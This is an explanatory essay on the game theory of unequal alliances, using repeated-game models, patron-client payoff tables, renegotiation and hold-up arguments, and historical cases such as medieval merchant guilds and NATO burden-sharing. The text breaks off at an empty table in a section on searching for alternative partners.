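# Reputation and commitment in repeated alliances: when breaking a deal pays because partners depend on you

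## What the question is, and the terms it needs

An alliance is an agreement between states to help one another, most often against a military threat. Firms make comparable agreements when one supplies another for years, or when a large company lets a smaller one into its market. Many of these agreements are unequal, with a patron supplying protection or access that a client needs. No court can make a great power defend a small one, and courts enforce only part of what firms expect of each other. Where courts can't enforce an agreement, each side has to rely on the other wanting to continue the relationship.

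Economists and political scientists have a standard account of why this is often enough. A party that cheats gains once but loses its partner's future cooperation, and if the future matters enough, the loss outweighs the gain. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, set out this reasoning for deals that no outsider polices, where the cheated party can only end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

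The threat of ending an agreement deters cheating only if the cheated party would really leave, and a party with no alternative may well stay. A small state beside a hostile neighbour may have no other protector available and be unable to defend itself alone. If its patron delivers half of what it promised, the small state may protest, pay more and remain an ally. The question is when a state or firm that breaks a deal keeps its partners, gets better terms or gains influence, and when it suffers the loss that the standard account predicts.

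### Repeated games and the weight of the future

Game theorists model continuing relationships as repeated games. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes for political scientists, starts from a "stage game", a single encounter in which each player picks an action and receives a payoff. The same players play this game repeatedly, and after each round everyone sees what everyone did. Players can therefore base their actions on what happened in earlier rounds, which makes it possible to threaten punishment.

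Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Repeated Games* uses trade between the United States and the European Union as its example. If both keep their markets open, each gets 10 per period. If one protects its industries while the other stays open, the protectionist gets 12 and the other gets 1. If both protect, each gets 4. In a single round, each side does better by protecting, whatever the other does, so both protect and each gets 4. With no fixed last round, each can threaten to protect forever after one violation, and free trade can then survive if each side values the next period at least a quarter as much as the present one.

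That weight is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff a period later is worth 0.81. A payoff of 1 in every period, forever, adds up to 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 2. Impatience is one reason to discount. Magazinnik also lists the chance that the game will change or end. This is probably the more important reason in alliances, since a government that doubts the treaty will outlast the decade has little reason to protect its later benefits.

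Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. Cheating in the round before it then can't make the last round any worse, so both cheat there too, and Slantchev shows that in games of this type cooperation unravels back to the start. The model therefore suits open-ended relationships, which American alliances have come to resemble. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad, cites figures from the political scientist Brian Blankenship showing that alliances other states formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, whereas American alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than forty.

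Punishment usually hurts the punisher too. In the trade example, a country that answers protection with protection gets 4 per period when it could have had 10. A punishment is credible if the victim would still choose to carry it out after the deal has been broken. Magazinnik asks whether the victim might prefer to ignore the breach. The victim might also renegotiate, which means agreeing on new terms after the breach and dropping the punishment. A victim with a great deal to lose has the strongest reasons to do either.

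In these textbook games the players cannot leave, so punishment is a hostile move inside a relationship that continues. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that in real societies people can cheat and run. They modelled partnerships that either side can end at will, after which each player may be matched with a random stranger who knows nothing of their past. Leaving lets a cheat escape punishment, but it can also protect a victim, as Kangas (2026) shows formally in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*. Earlier theorists had shown that one player in a repeated game can sometimes force a fixed relation between the two sides' total payoffs, whatever the opponent does, by letting gains in some rounds offset losses in others. Kangas proved that when the opponent can leave after any round, the player can force only relations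 that already balance within each round, because the opponent may be gone before the offsetting rounds arrive. However, Kangas sets the payoff after exit at zero, whereas in alliances it differs from one client to the next.

### Outside options and dependence

A party's outside option is what it gets if the alliance ends, either alone or with another partner. Its dependence is how much it would lose, which is what it gets inside the alliance minus its outside option. In *Interdependence and power* (1980), Baldwin surveyed how scholars had used the word "dependence" and found two meanings. In the first, a country depends on another if events there affect it. In the second, it depends on another if ending their relationship would leave it worse off. Baldwin argued that writers on world affairs had meant the second for centuries. That meaning matters here because the force of a threat to leave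 depends on how much the other side would lose.

Baldwin took the clearest statement of this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1945 that what a country gains from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped. The same is true of alliances, so a patron that gives a client generous benefits also makes the client dependent on it.

A client can do badly in an alliance, know it, and still be dependent, because the benefit of a relationship is measured against the alternative. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected to defining interdependence by mutual benefit because two rivals in an arms race might both be happier with no contact at all. Baldwin replied that either rival could stop racing at any time, and that each continues because it expects stopping to be worse.

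Baldwin also retells a story from Norman Angell, a British writer on international politics before the First World War. Two men are in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard if he does not work harder, and the bailer answers that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that neither could use force on the other, but this depends on the two needing each other equally. If the rower had a life jacket, the bailer's answer would be much weaker.

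### A patron, a client and their payoffs

A small example makes these terms exact. In each period a patron either honours its deal with a client or exploits the client, which means pushing the client's share below the agreed terms, towards the client's outside option. The client receives the resulting payoff, then decides whether to stay for the next period or leave. While they are apart, each side gets its outside option, which is 3 for the patron and *w* for the client. The value of *w* is left open because the outcome depends on it.

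| In a given period | Patron gets | Client gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied, patron honours the deal | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Allied, patron exploits the client | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Apart | 3 | *w* | 3 + *w* |

The units are arbitrary and combine security, money and freedom of action, minus whatever is given up to get them. Exploitation takes 5 units from the client and gives the patron 3, so 2 are lost. This loss is a reasonable guess about real alliances, where a client that no longer trusts its patron spends money duplicating what the patron was supposed to provide. In an honoured alliance the patron's dependence is 4 − 3 = 1, and the client's is 6 − *w*.

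If *w* is 5, the client's dependence is 1, the same as the patron's. This describes a country that has a defensible border and its own arms industry, or one that another great power would soon take as an ally. If *w* is 0, as for a small state beside a hostile neighbour, the client's dependence is 6, and even an alliance in which the patron exploits it, worth 1 per period, is better than none. Whether the first client's departure would hurt the patron enough to make it keep the deal also depends on the discount factor.

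Nobody can observe *w* directly, but planners try to estimate parts of it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) asked what Europe would need to defend itself against Russia without the United States. According to the summary in RealClearWorld's *Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025), replacing key parts of the American contribution would cost about one trillion dollars, and an American departure would open a "window of vulnerability". The National (2025) reported that the items include ten more nuclear submarines, which take a decade each to build, and twenty more destroyers. The delay matters as much as the price, because Europe's outside option is much worse next year than it will be in fifteen years if Europe spends the money.

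So *w* can change, partly through clients' own choices. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on US-European relations, describes European governments shifting their arms purchases away from American systems and rethinking their nuclear options, though their dependence on American capabilities slows them down. Heuclin (2026), reporting on the IISS's annual survey of armed forces, likewise found record growth in European military spending alongside wide remaining shortfalls. A client's outside option can also fall, for example if it builds its air force around the patron's aircraft and spare parts. Economists call it hold-up when a patron demands better terms after its partner has made an investment it cannot take back. A client that sees this coming may refuse to invest, which is one reason a patron might want a commitment, an arrangement that makes its own later choice predictable by removing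 or penalising the alternatives.

The table is simplified: real patrons have more than two options, and real clients have choices short of leaving. Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, places American support for Europe on a spectrum from full and immediate to absent, with delayed, partial or conditional help as the realistic middle. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, studies a party that cannot exit but can adjust its effort in response to how much the other side takes, while the taking depletes what is left for both. A trapped client may also adjust its effort, and the patron's payoff of 7 may not last.

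### Abandonment and entrapment

Most writers on alliances now use terms from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described a state's two fears in an alliance, which are being left without an ally's help (abandonment) and being pulled into an ally's conflict against its will (entrapment). Snyder credited both ideas to Michael Mandelbaum and used abandonment narrowly, to mean reneging on a specific obligation rather than switching sides or openly leaving the alliance. In the example, a patron that stays formally allied but fails to turn up in a crisis is both exploiting and abandoning its client.

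Reducing one of these fears can increase the other. A state that backs its ally firmly to avoid losing it may encourage the ally to take risks, while a state that restrains its ally may drive it away (Peh, Park and Paik 2026). Germany in 1914 is the textbook case of entrapment, though a disputed one. In the usual account, Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia drew Germany into a general war, but Snyder himself noted that historians such as Fritz Fischer thought Germany had wanted the war.

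Fear of entrapment gives a patron a reason to keep its promises vague. Snyder observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment also increases a state's bargaining power over its ally, whereas a firm, explicit one increases its leverage over the enemy. A patron therefore cannot maximize both. The terms also depend on which partner needs the other more, as French diplomacy before 1914 shows. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it tightened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France obtained a firmer British commitment.

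Snyder also separated two kinds of dependence that the number 4 in the table combines. European members of NATO depended on the United States directly, for their own defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it had a strategic interest in keeping Soviet power out of Western Europe. A patron's threats to leave are harder to believe when it has a large indirect stake, however weak its clients are. *Alliance politics* (Snyder 1997) developed the theory into an account of bargaining between allies, based on twenty-two episodes from 1879 to 1914.

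### What it means for a breach to pay

Game theorists call breaking a deal "defecting", and people who say that defecting pays can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean a one-time gain. In the example, the patron gets 7 in one period by breaking the deal, instead of 4 by honouring it. Nearly every tempting breach brings a gain like this, so showing that one exists settles very little.

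People who say that breaking a deal pays may mean that it wins better terms from the same partner, so that the client stays but accepts less than 6 from then on. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that theorists had blurred bargaining over which deal to have with enforcing a deal against cheating. A state may threaten to stop cooperating because it wants to rewrite the terms, with no wish to end the relationship. Fearon added that caring about the future helps to enforce a deal but also makes it worth holding out longer for a good one. Defense Priorities interprets recent American policy in this way. In its account, President Trump used the presence of American troops to bargain for higher European defence spending, the Europeans pledged 5 percent of GDP in 2025, and the troops stayed. It thinks, however, that the pledges are not worth much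 and that America got a bad deal. The case also involves a threat to leave, which is not yet a breach.

Or they may mean influence over other partners, who watch and draw conclusions. Two reputations are at stake. A reputation for keeping promises is others' belief that a party will deliver to those who meet its terms. A reputation for walking away is others' belief that it will leave if they refuse its terms. Dropping a client that never paid its share could strengthen a party's reputation for walking away without much damage to its reputation for keeping promises. Dropping one that had done everything asked of it would probably damage its reputation for keeping promises badly, though frightened clients might still pay up for a while.

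Under any of these meanings, a patron gains from a breach only if it ends up better off than it would have by honouring the deal, over the whole period it cares about. Keeping the partner is not enough to prove this. A patron may extract an extra payment this year but prompt its client to start raising *w*, which hurts the patron later.

No single kind of evidence is enough to make that comparison. Laboratory experiments come closest to a clean test, since an experimenter can fix the payoffs and change only whether a cheated partner may leave. They should show whether the ability to leave is what deters cheating, among people playing for modest sums. Statistical records of alliances and treaties can show whether states that broke their word later found fewer partners or worse terms, but states choose when to break their word, and presumably do it when they expect to get away with it. Surveys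 can show whether the public in a client state loses trust in an unreliable patron, and whether it then wants to leave, to arm or to pay more, but the government may still do something else.

Historical cases are needed to establish the order of events: what the patron did, what alternatives the client had at that moment, and what each side ended up with. Contracts between firms offer prices, which diplomacy rarely does. When a company breaks an agreement with a supplier, there is often a record of the damages, the new terms and the supplier's other customers. However, the supplier can go to court, which the client state in the example cannot do.

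## Theory: when a dependent partner can punish a broken deal

In the example, the patron gains 3 units immediately by exploiting the client. If the client then leaves, the patron loses 1 unit in every period they are apart. The patron benefits from the breach if the client stays, and can also benefit if the client leaves, provided the patron cares little about later periods.

### Leaving for good

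Take a client whose outside option, *w*, is 2, and suppose that it answers any exploitation by leaving permanently. Write δ for the discount factor. A payoff of 1 in every period adds up to 1/(1 − δ), so a patron that always honours the deal gets 4/(1 − δ). A patron that exploits gets 7 now and 3 in each later period. Honouring is at least as good when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 7 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 3/4. At a discount factor of 0.8, honouring the deal is worth 20 and exploiting the client is worth 19, so the patron keeps its word. At 0.7, honouring is worth 13.3 and exploiting is worth 14, so the patron breaks the deal even though it knows the client will leave.

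The client must also be willing to leave. A client that has been exploited and expects to be exploited again gets 1 per period inside the alliance and 2 outside it, so it leaves. The patron has no reason to treat a client well if the client is going to leave anyway. Each side's expectation makes the other's reasonable, so the threat to leave is credible.

If *w* is 0, as for a small state beside a hostile neighbour, the client stays even if it expects exploitation in every future period, because being alone is worse. The patron collects 7 in every period, worth 70 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 40 for honouring the deal. Greater patience doesn't change this, because breaking the deal brings the patron no future loss. The client would do better alone only if *w* were above 1, its payoff while the patron exploits it.

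The patron's own alternatives also affect whether it keeps a deal. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options*, studied the prisoner's dilemma, the type of game in the trade example, but let one player leave after each round. That player cooperates only if its discount factor is at least (*g* − *c*)/(*g* − *v*), where *g* is its payoff from cheating, *c* from cooperating and *v* from leaving. For the patron this is (7 − 4)/(7 − 3), again 3/4. If the patron's payoff from leaving rose from 3 to 3.5, perhaps because it found another site for its bases, the threshold would rise to 6/7.

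An uncertain alternative can instead sustain cooperation for a time. In one of their numerical examples, a player with a discount factor of 0.6 cheats and leaves if it can always get 6 outside the relationship. If the outside offer is 7.5 or 4.5 with equal chance in each period, the player cooperates until the good offer comes, then leaves. A patron that might one day find a better partner could similarly keep its promises for now, though this may not last long.

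### Leaving for a while

The client with *w* = 0 looked helpless because it expected exploitation whatever it did. It could instead leave for a limited time and then return to the original terms. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that if two players are patient enough, credible strategies of this kind can sustain any pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than its reservation value. A player's reservation value is the least to which the other can hold it. The patron's is 3, because the client can always leave. The client's is 1 or *w*, whichever is larger. The honoured deal gives the patron 4 and the client 6, so each gets more than its reservation value whenever *w* is below 6.

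Their plan has both players punish for a fixed number of periods, then return to the deal, and restart the punishment if either departs from it. Adapted to the example, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides, the plan has the client leave for four periods if the patron exploits it, then return to honoured terms. If the client fails to leave, or comes back early, the patron exploits it and the four periods start again. The patron loses nothing by exploiting then, because the client will leave next either way.

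The patron gains 3 from a breach and then loses 1 in each of the next four periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 3.0951, slightly more than the gain. Three periods of losses would total only 2.439, too little to deter the breach.

The client, at the start of the absence, expects *w* for four periods and then 6 in every period after that. The four periods carry weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which add up to 3.439. The restored deal is worth 60 from the day it resumes, and 0.6561 × 60 = 39.366 as seen from the start of the absence. Putting up with exploitation forever is worth 10. The client therefore leaves if

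3.439*w* + 39.366 ≥ 10,

which holds when *w* is above about −8.5. The small state with *w* = 0 gets 39.366 by leaving and 10 by staying, so it goes. Putting off its departure by a period doesn't help, because it takes one more round of exploitation and still has the whole absence ahead of it. And once it has left, every period that passes brings the restored deal closer, so it has no reason to give up halfway.

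The same calculation for other discount factors shows how much patience matters:

| Discount factor | Periods apart needed to deter the patron | Lowest *w* at which the client will leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Forever | 1 |
| 0.80 | 7 | −0.3 |
| 0.85 | 5 | −3.0 |
| 0.90 | 4 | −8.5 |
| 0.95 | 4 | −21.0 |

An impatient patron needs a longer absence to deter it, and an impatient client puts less value on the reward at the end.

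The reward for finishing the punishment is essential when punishing hurts the victim more than the offender, as it normally does when the victim is a dependent client. With *w* = 0, the client loses 6 and the patron loses 1 in each period apart. Earlier theorists had proposed making punishers follow through by threatening to punish them if they did not, and backing each threat with another. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this can fail when players discount the future. If each punisher suffers more than its target, each further punishment must be longer than the one before, but distant periods count for so little that extra length soon adds almost nothing. Returning to good terms after a fixed time avoids this problem.

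*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) gives these plans a simple general form. A strategy consists of an initial path, which the players follow if nobody cheats, and a punishment path for each player who does. An optimal penal code uses the harshest credible punishment for each player. If that punishment can't prevent a breach, no other credible one can, so a theorist needs to check only that one. A client with *w* = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9 would stay away for at most seventeen periods, because 6 × 0.9¹⁷ is just above the 1 it could get by giving in. The patron would lose 7.5 over those seventeen periods, enough to outweigh a one-time gain more than twice the one in the table.

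Negative values of *w* describe hardship, such as shortages, border raids or the cost of a crash rearmament, but not the loss of the state. A client that a neighbour would conquer during the four periods stays, because it would never reach the restored terms and their value of 39.366. A risk of conquest, rather than a certainty, lowers the value of leaving by less. Suppose that *w* is 0, that each period apart carries a one-in-five chance of conquest, and that a conquered client gets 0 ever after. The chance of surviving all four periods is 0.8⁴, about 41 percent, which reduces the value of leaving to about 16, still more than the 10 from staying. At a one-in-three chance the value falls to about 8, and the client puts up with exploitation.

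Some victims of broken deals could easily leave and return. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of medieval trade, describes how, around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish merchants a 10 percent tariff when Islamic law specified 5 percent. The merchants sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the extra charge. But the merchants had a rival port, so their outside option was far better than that of the small state in the example.

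For a client with *w* below 1, the theory therefore allows two outcomes under the same payoffs. The patron may exploit the client forever because both expect it to stay, or honour the deal because both expect the client to respond to a breach by leaving for a while and then returning. Patience makes the second outcome possible but not certain, and a client that has never walked out may have trouble convincing its patron that it would. A patron that is unsure whether the client would leave might honour the deal as a precaution.

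### Settling instead of punishing

Both sides lose while they are apart, so both would gain by renegotiating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk to each other would carry out such a punishment. If the patron expects to renegotiate, the prospect of an absence no longer deters it.

They proposed a test called weak renegotiation-proofness. A plan fails if it ever leads the players into a situation that both like less than another situation arising under the same plan. They then worked out which deals between patient players could pass. To protect a deal against one player, there must be a punishment that holds that player below its agreed payoff, even if it cheats during the punishment. The other player must do at least as well during the punishment as under the deal, so that it has no reason to forgive.

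Leaving fails this test for every client in the example. The client gets 6 in the honoured alliance and *w* outside it, and *w* is below 6 for any client with a reason to be allied. Even the country with *w* = 5, which loses only 1 per period by leaving, would do better to accept an apology.

A punishment that benefits the victim can survive renegotiation. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each. After one of them cheats, it must cooperate for some periods while its victim does not, which gives the victim 3 and the cheat −1. The victim has no reason to end the punishment early, and the cheat accepts it because mutual cooperation resumes afterwards.

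The client with *w* = 0 can do the equivalent by staying out until the patron has paid compensation. If it demands 7 units in one period, after which the honoured deal resumes, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the client gets 7 + 54 = 61 by holding out for the payment and 60 by forgiving at once. The patron gets 3 − 7 = −4 in the period when it pays, then 4 in each later period, a total of 32. Refusing forever would leave it with 30, so it pays. Counted from the period of the breach, breaking the deal would give the patron 7 + 0.9 × 32 = 35.8, compared with 40 for keeping its word, so it does not break the deal.

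Dependence limits this remedy too. The payment must be at least 6 − *w*, or the client would rather forgive. The patron won't pay more than 9, since beyond that it prefers to stay apart. If *w* is below −3, no single payment satisfies both. Within these limits, the amount a client could obtain depends on bargaining.

A client that always settles without compensation still has some protection if its outside option, *w*, is better than being exploited, because it will leave for good if it expects to average less than *w*. Ignoring discounting, a patron could break the deal in up to four periods out of five with a client whose *w* is 2, and in up to one out of five with a client whose *w* is 5. The patron could therefore take nearly all of what such a client gains from the alliance over its outside option.

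Very unequal deals can also be hard to protect when players renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin studied two identical firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and found that the agreement survives only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of the profits. A firm with a smaller share has little to lose, and its rival can't punish it severely while still earning its own large share. The patron in the example is in a similar position, because it gets only 1 unit more from the honoured alliance than it would alone.

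*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistaken step in Farrell and Maskin's proof that certain conditions are enough to make a deal renegotiation-proof, by making those conditions slightly stricter. Punishment by leaving is still not renegotiation-proof, because it fails a condition that every renegotiation-proof deal must meet.

Real partners may not settle so readily. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* acknowledges that economists have found it hard to model renegotiation convincingly. An offer to forget a breach can hurt the side that makes it if both sides expect that side to get worse terms from then on. Governments also answer to voters and rivals who may object to a quick reconciliation.

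Medieval Genoa once ended a trade ban without securing enough protection for its merchants. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, on the trade route to the Persian Gulf, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later the ruler promised to repay everything and to treat the merchants well. Genoa lifted the ban and the merchants went back, but robbers took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of them. A later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return, but they stayed away because he could not give the guarantees they wanted.

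### One client among many

A great power usually has many clients and may lose little when one leaves. Suppose that a patron has ten clients and would lose 10 per period if all of them left, an average of 1 per client. Because their contributions overlap, it would lose only 0.2 per period if just one left. At a discount factor of 0.9, one client's permanent departure means a total loss of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, less than the 3 the patron gains by exploiting that client. If all ten would leave in response, the patron would lose 90, more than the 30 it could gain by exploiting all ten at once.

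Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used this reasoning to explain the merchant guilds of medieval Europe. Merchants who brought goods to a foreign city depended on its ruler for protection. Once they had arrived, the ruler could withhold that protection or seize their goods, and armies of the time could rarely punish a distant city.

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* models a city that taxes the trade passing through it and bears the cost of protecting each merchant. The total value of the city's trade grows with the number of merchants until it reaches a maximum, where adding or losing one merchant makes no difference to the total.

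- If only a cheated merchant stays away, the ruler can't be trusted once trade has reached its most valuable level. Cheating a few merchants saves the cost of protecting them, and losing their future business costs almost nothing.
- If news spreads to a limited number of others, the result is the same. Even if ten merchants stay away for each one that the ruler cheats, ten times almost nothing is still almost nothing.
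- If a guild can announce an embargo that all merchants observe, the ruler stands to lose its average profit per merchant, which is large. With a tax of 5 percent and protection costs of 2 percent, for example, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.4 or more keeps its word.
- If the guild can't enforce the embargo, some merchants will break it. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can therefore offer good terms and be believed.

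The last step is a problem for allies who try to act together. An exploited client's neighbours have suffered nothing, and each would give up 6 − *w* per period to help it. The more of them leave, the more the patron will offer those who stay. Fudenberg and Maskin's result for three or more players likewise relies on being able to reward those who carried out a punishment. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) showed that a group can sustain cooperation by expelling cheats even though each expulsion also hurts the remaining members, so the loss to the punishers does not by itself rule out collective punishment.

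The German merchants in Bruges illustrate the difficulty. In 1280 they and most of the city's other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in protest at constant abuses. They returned after two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose association could not control merchants back home. The German towns gradually acquired that control. In 1284 they embargoed Norway, stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and shut the merchants of Bremen out of their foreign trading posts for refusing to take part. The Germans embargoed Bruges alone from 1307 to 1309 and made the city keep its agreements. When they imposed another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, one of the German towns. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to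 terms in 1360.

Scholars disagree about which powers guilds needed to punish a broken deal. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argued that a guild had to be able to limit its membership but did not need to police its members. The Bruges embargo of 1358 can't easily settle this, because the German towns threatened anyone who broke it with permanent exclusion, which is both a penalty and a limit on membership.

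Client states that leave a patron together have an advantage over the merchants because they may be able to defend each other, which improves each state's outside option. But a state that gives up its protector to support a neighbour may be putting its own territory at risk, while a merchant who stays away from Bruges loses a market.

### When either partner can leave

Firms that form alliances can usually both walk away. In *Modeling alliance activity*, Arend and Seale (2005) represented such an alliance as a repeated prisoner's dilemma that either firm may leave at each stage. In their solution, each partner's expected average payoff equals its opportunity cost, which is the value of its outside option. For the patron and client, those payoffs would be 3 and *w*, so neither would gain from the alliance. Arend and Seale also concluded that firms could probably do better than tit-for-tat,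 the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

This result is much gloomier than the folk theorem, under which patient partners can keep the whole gain from an honoured deal. The two are compatible because the folk theorem establishes what partners could achieve and does not predict that they will. The result also applies only to some alliances. A follow-up paper, *Modeling alliance activity* (2006), sets the payoff from leaving between the payoffs from mutual cheating and mutual cooperation. In the patron's alliance, this corresponds to clients with *w* between 1 and 6, who do better by leaving than by being exploited. The small state with *w* = 0 is outside this range.

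Other work, however, suggests that the freedom to leave can increase cooperation. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated partnerships like those that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara had modelled, in which either player can leave for a stranger. The chance to cheat and then leave rules out full cooperation from the first round, so successful pairs withheld cooperation until staying together had become worth something. Average cooperation was still 42 percent higher than in simulations where nobody could leave, partly because dependable players stayed with each other. That figure depends on the range of payoffs simulated. The model fits states less well than it fits people or small firms, because states have few potential protectors and know a good deal about each one's past.

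### The conditions for unpunished exploitation

A patron can exploit a client in every period and keep it if all of the following hold:

- The client would be worse off alone than it is under exploitation, which in the example means that *w* is below 1, and it can't raise *w* above that level while it waits.
- The client can't make a temporary departure work. It might not survive the absence, it might value the future too little to sit it out, or it might not expect the patron to restore the terms. It might also be known to come back without compensation.
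- The other clients won't leave on its behalf, or the patron can buy off enough of them to make their departure harmless.

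## Theory: how dependence divides the gains, and why a patron may want to bind itself

In the example, the patron gets 4 units and the client gets 6 if the deal is honoured. They could plausibly have agreed to those terms when the client's outside option was worth 5. If that option later falls in value, the patron can ask for more. A client that expects this may keep its outside option high, even though this reduces both sides' gains.

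### Splitting the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two bargainers divide a gain. In the rule's simplest form, each bargainer gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet, such as that the bargainers leave no gain unclaimed and that two bargainers in identical positions get the same.

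The alliance is worth 10 in total. The patron could get 3 on its own and the client 5, which leaves 2 to split equally. The patron therefore gets 3 + 1 = 4 and the client gets 5 + 1 = 6. If the client could instead get *w* on its own, it gets *w* + (10 − 3 − *w*)/2 = 3.5 + *w*/2 in the alliance, and the patron gets 6.5 − *w*/2. Each time *w* falls by one unit, half a unit moves from the client to the patron.

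This rule suits a dispute in which cooperation stops until the two sides agree, since each side relies on its outside option in the meantime. If the alliance continues during the talks, game theorists usually find that an outside option matters only when it is better than the offer on the table. A patron that can't suspend its protection during a dispute may therefore gain little from its client's weakness.

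Other models allow many splits. In *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, a worker with a better outside offer reopens talks with the current employer. If both are patient, the wage can end up anywhere between the outside offer and the entire net surplus, and the worker sometimes leaves. Nash's equal split is an assumption between these extremes, and the exact numbers below depend on it.

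### Reopening the deal

Suppose the alliance reaches its full value of 10 only if the client disbands forces that duplicate the patron's, and that without those forces the client's outside option drops from 5 to 0. They agree on 4 for the patron and 6 for the client, and the client disbands its forces. The patron then asks for new terms. The alliance is now worth 7 more than the two could get apart, so Nash's rule gives the patron 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 and leaves the client 3.5.

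This is a hold-up problem, in which the client's disarmament is the investment it can't reverse. The patron has broken its word, kept its partner and gained 2.5 per period, worth 25 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. It also does nearly as well as it would by exploiting the client outright, which would bring 7.

A client that expects this will keep its forces. If those forces cost 1.5 per period, the alliance is worth 8.5, only 0.5 more than the two sides would get in total without it. The patron then gets 3.25 and the client 5.25.

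| | Patron gets | Client gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client disbands, patron keeps to the terms | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Client disbands, patron reopens the deal | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Client expects this and stays armed | 3.25 | 5.25 | 8.5 |

The client stays armed because that gives it 5.25 rather than 3.5. The patron would get 4 per period if it could bind itself to the original terms, 0.75 more than it gets when it is free to reopen them.

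The promise doesn't have to be completely reliable. If the client thinks the patron will reopen the deal with probability *p*, disbanding is worth 6 − 2.5*p* on average, which is more than 5.25 if *p* is below 30 percent. A patron that reopened deals slightly less than 30 percent of the time would average nearly 4.75, more than it gets by always keeping its word. So a patron can profit from breaking some of its deals, as long as clients still expect it to honour most of them. A client that weighs losses more heavily than equal gains would tolerate a lower probability of reopening.

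A patron could also pay the client in advance for the freedom to reopen the terms. Disbanding and then accepting the reopened terms lowers the client's payoff by 5.25 − 3.5 = 1.75 per period, or 17.5 in all at a discount factor of 0.9. It raises the patron's payoff by 6.5 − 3.25 = 3.25 per period, or 32.5 in all. Any lump sum between those totals, paid as the client disbands, leaves both better off without any promise about later terms. Military aid and rent for bases may partly work this way. But 17.5 is more than four periods of the patron's payoff under the honoured deal, and a government would have to raise the money long before it received most of the benefits.

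Even a client that can't credibly leave may be able to punish hold-up by rebuilding its forces. Suppose rebuilding also costs 1.5 per period and the client's outside option stays at 0 until the work is finished. During rebuilding, the alliance is worth 8.5, of which the patron gets 3 + 2.75 = 5.75 and the client gets 2.75. Afterwards the client stays armed for good, so the patron gets 3.25 and the client gets 5.25.

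Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the client needs three periods to rebuild. A patron that reopens the deal gains 1.75 per period while the client rebuilds, with a present value of 1.75 × 2.71 = 4.74. It then loses 0.75 per period, with a present value of 0.75 × 7.29 = 5.47, so it keeps to the original terms. If rebuilding takes four periods or more, reopening the deal pays. The client would get 3.5 in every period by giving in, so it rebuilds if that takes no more than eleven periods and otherwise accepts 3.5 permanently. Slow rebuilding therefore favours a patron that breaks its word, and a client can protect itself by keeping a small force that it could expand quickly.

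### Looking for another partner

A patron's own alternatives also matter, perhaps even if it never uses them. Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, modelled a single joint military action. The initiator, which proposes the action, needs one partner. Success is worth 1 to each participant, and the action costs more than 1, so neither would act alone. The ally offers to pay part of the cost. The initiator can accept, ask again later, or pay a search cost, *c*, to approach a country outside the alliance, whose offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

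If the ally has offered *r*, a search helps only when the outside offer is higher. The average improvement, counting failures as zero, is (1 − *r*)²/2, and the initiator searches if this is more than *c*. The ally can therefore prevent a search by offering 1 − √(2*c*). For an action that costs 1.4, this gives the following results:

| Search cost | Ally pays | Initiator pays | Ally's net gain | Initiator's net gain |
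|---|---|---|---|---|
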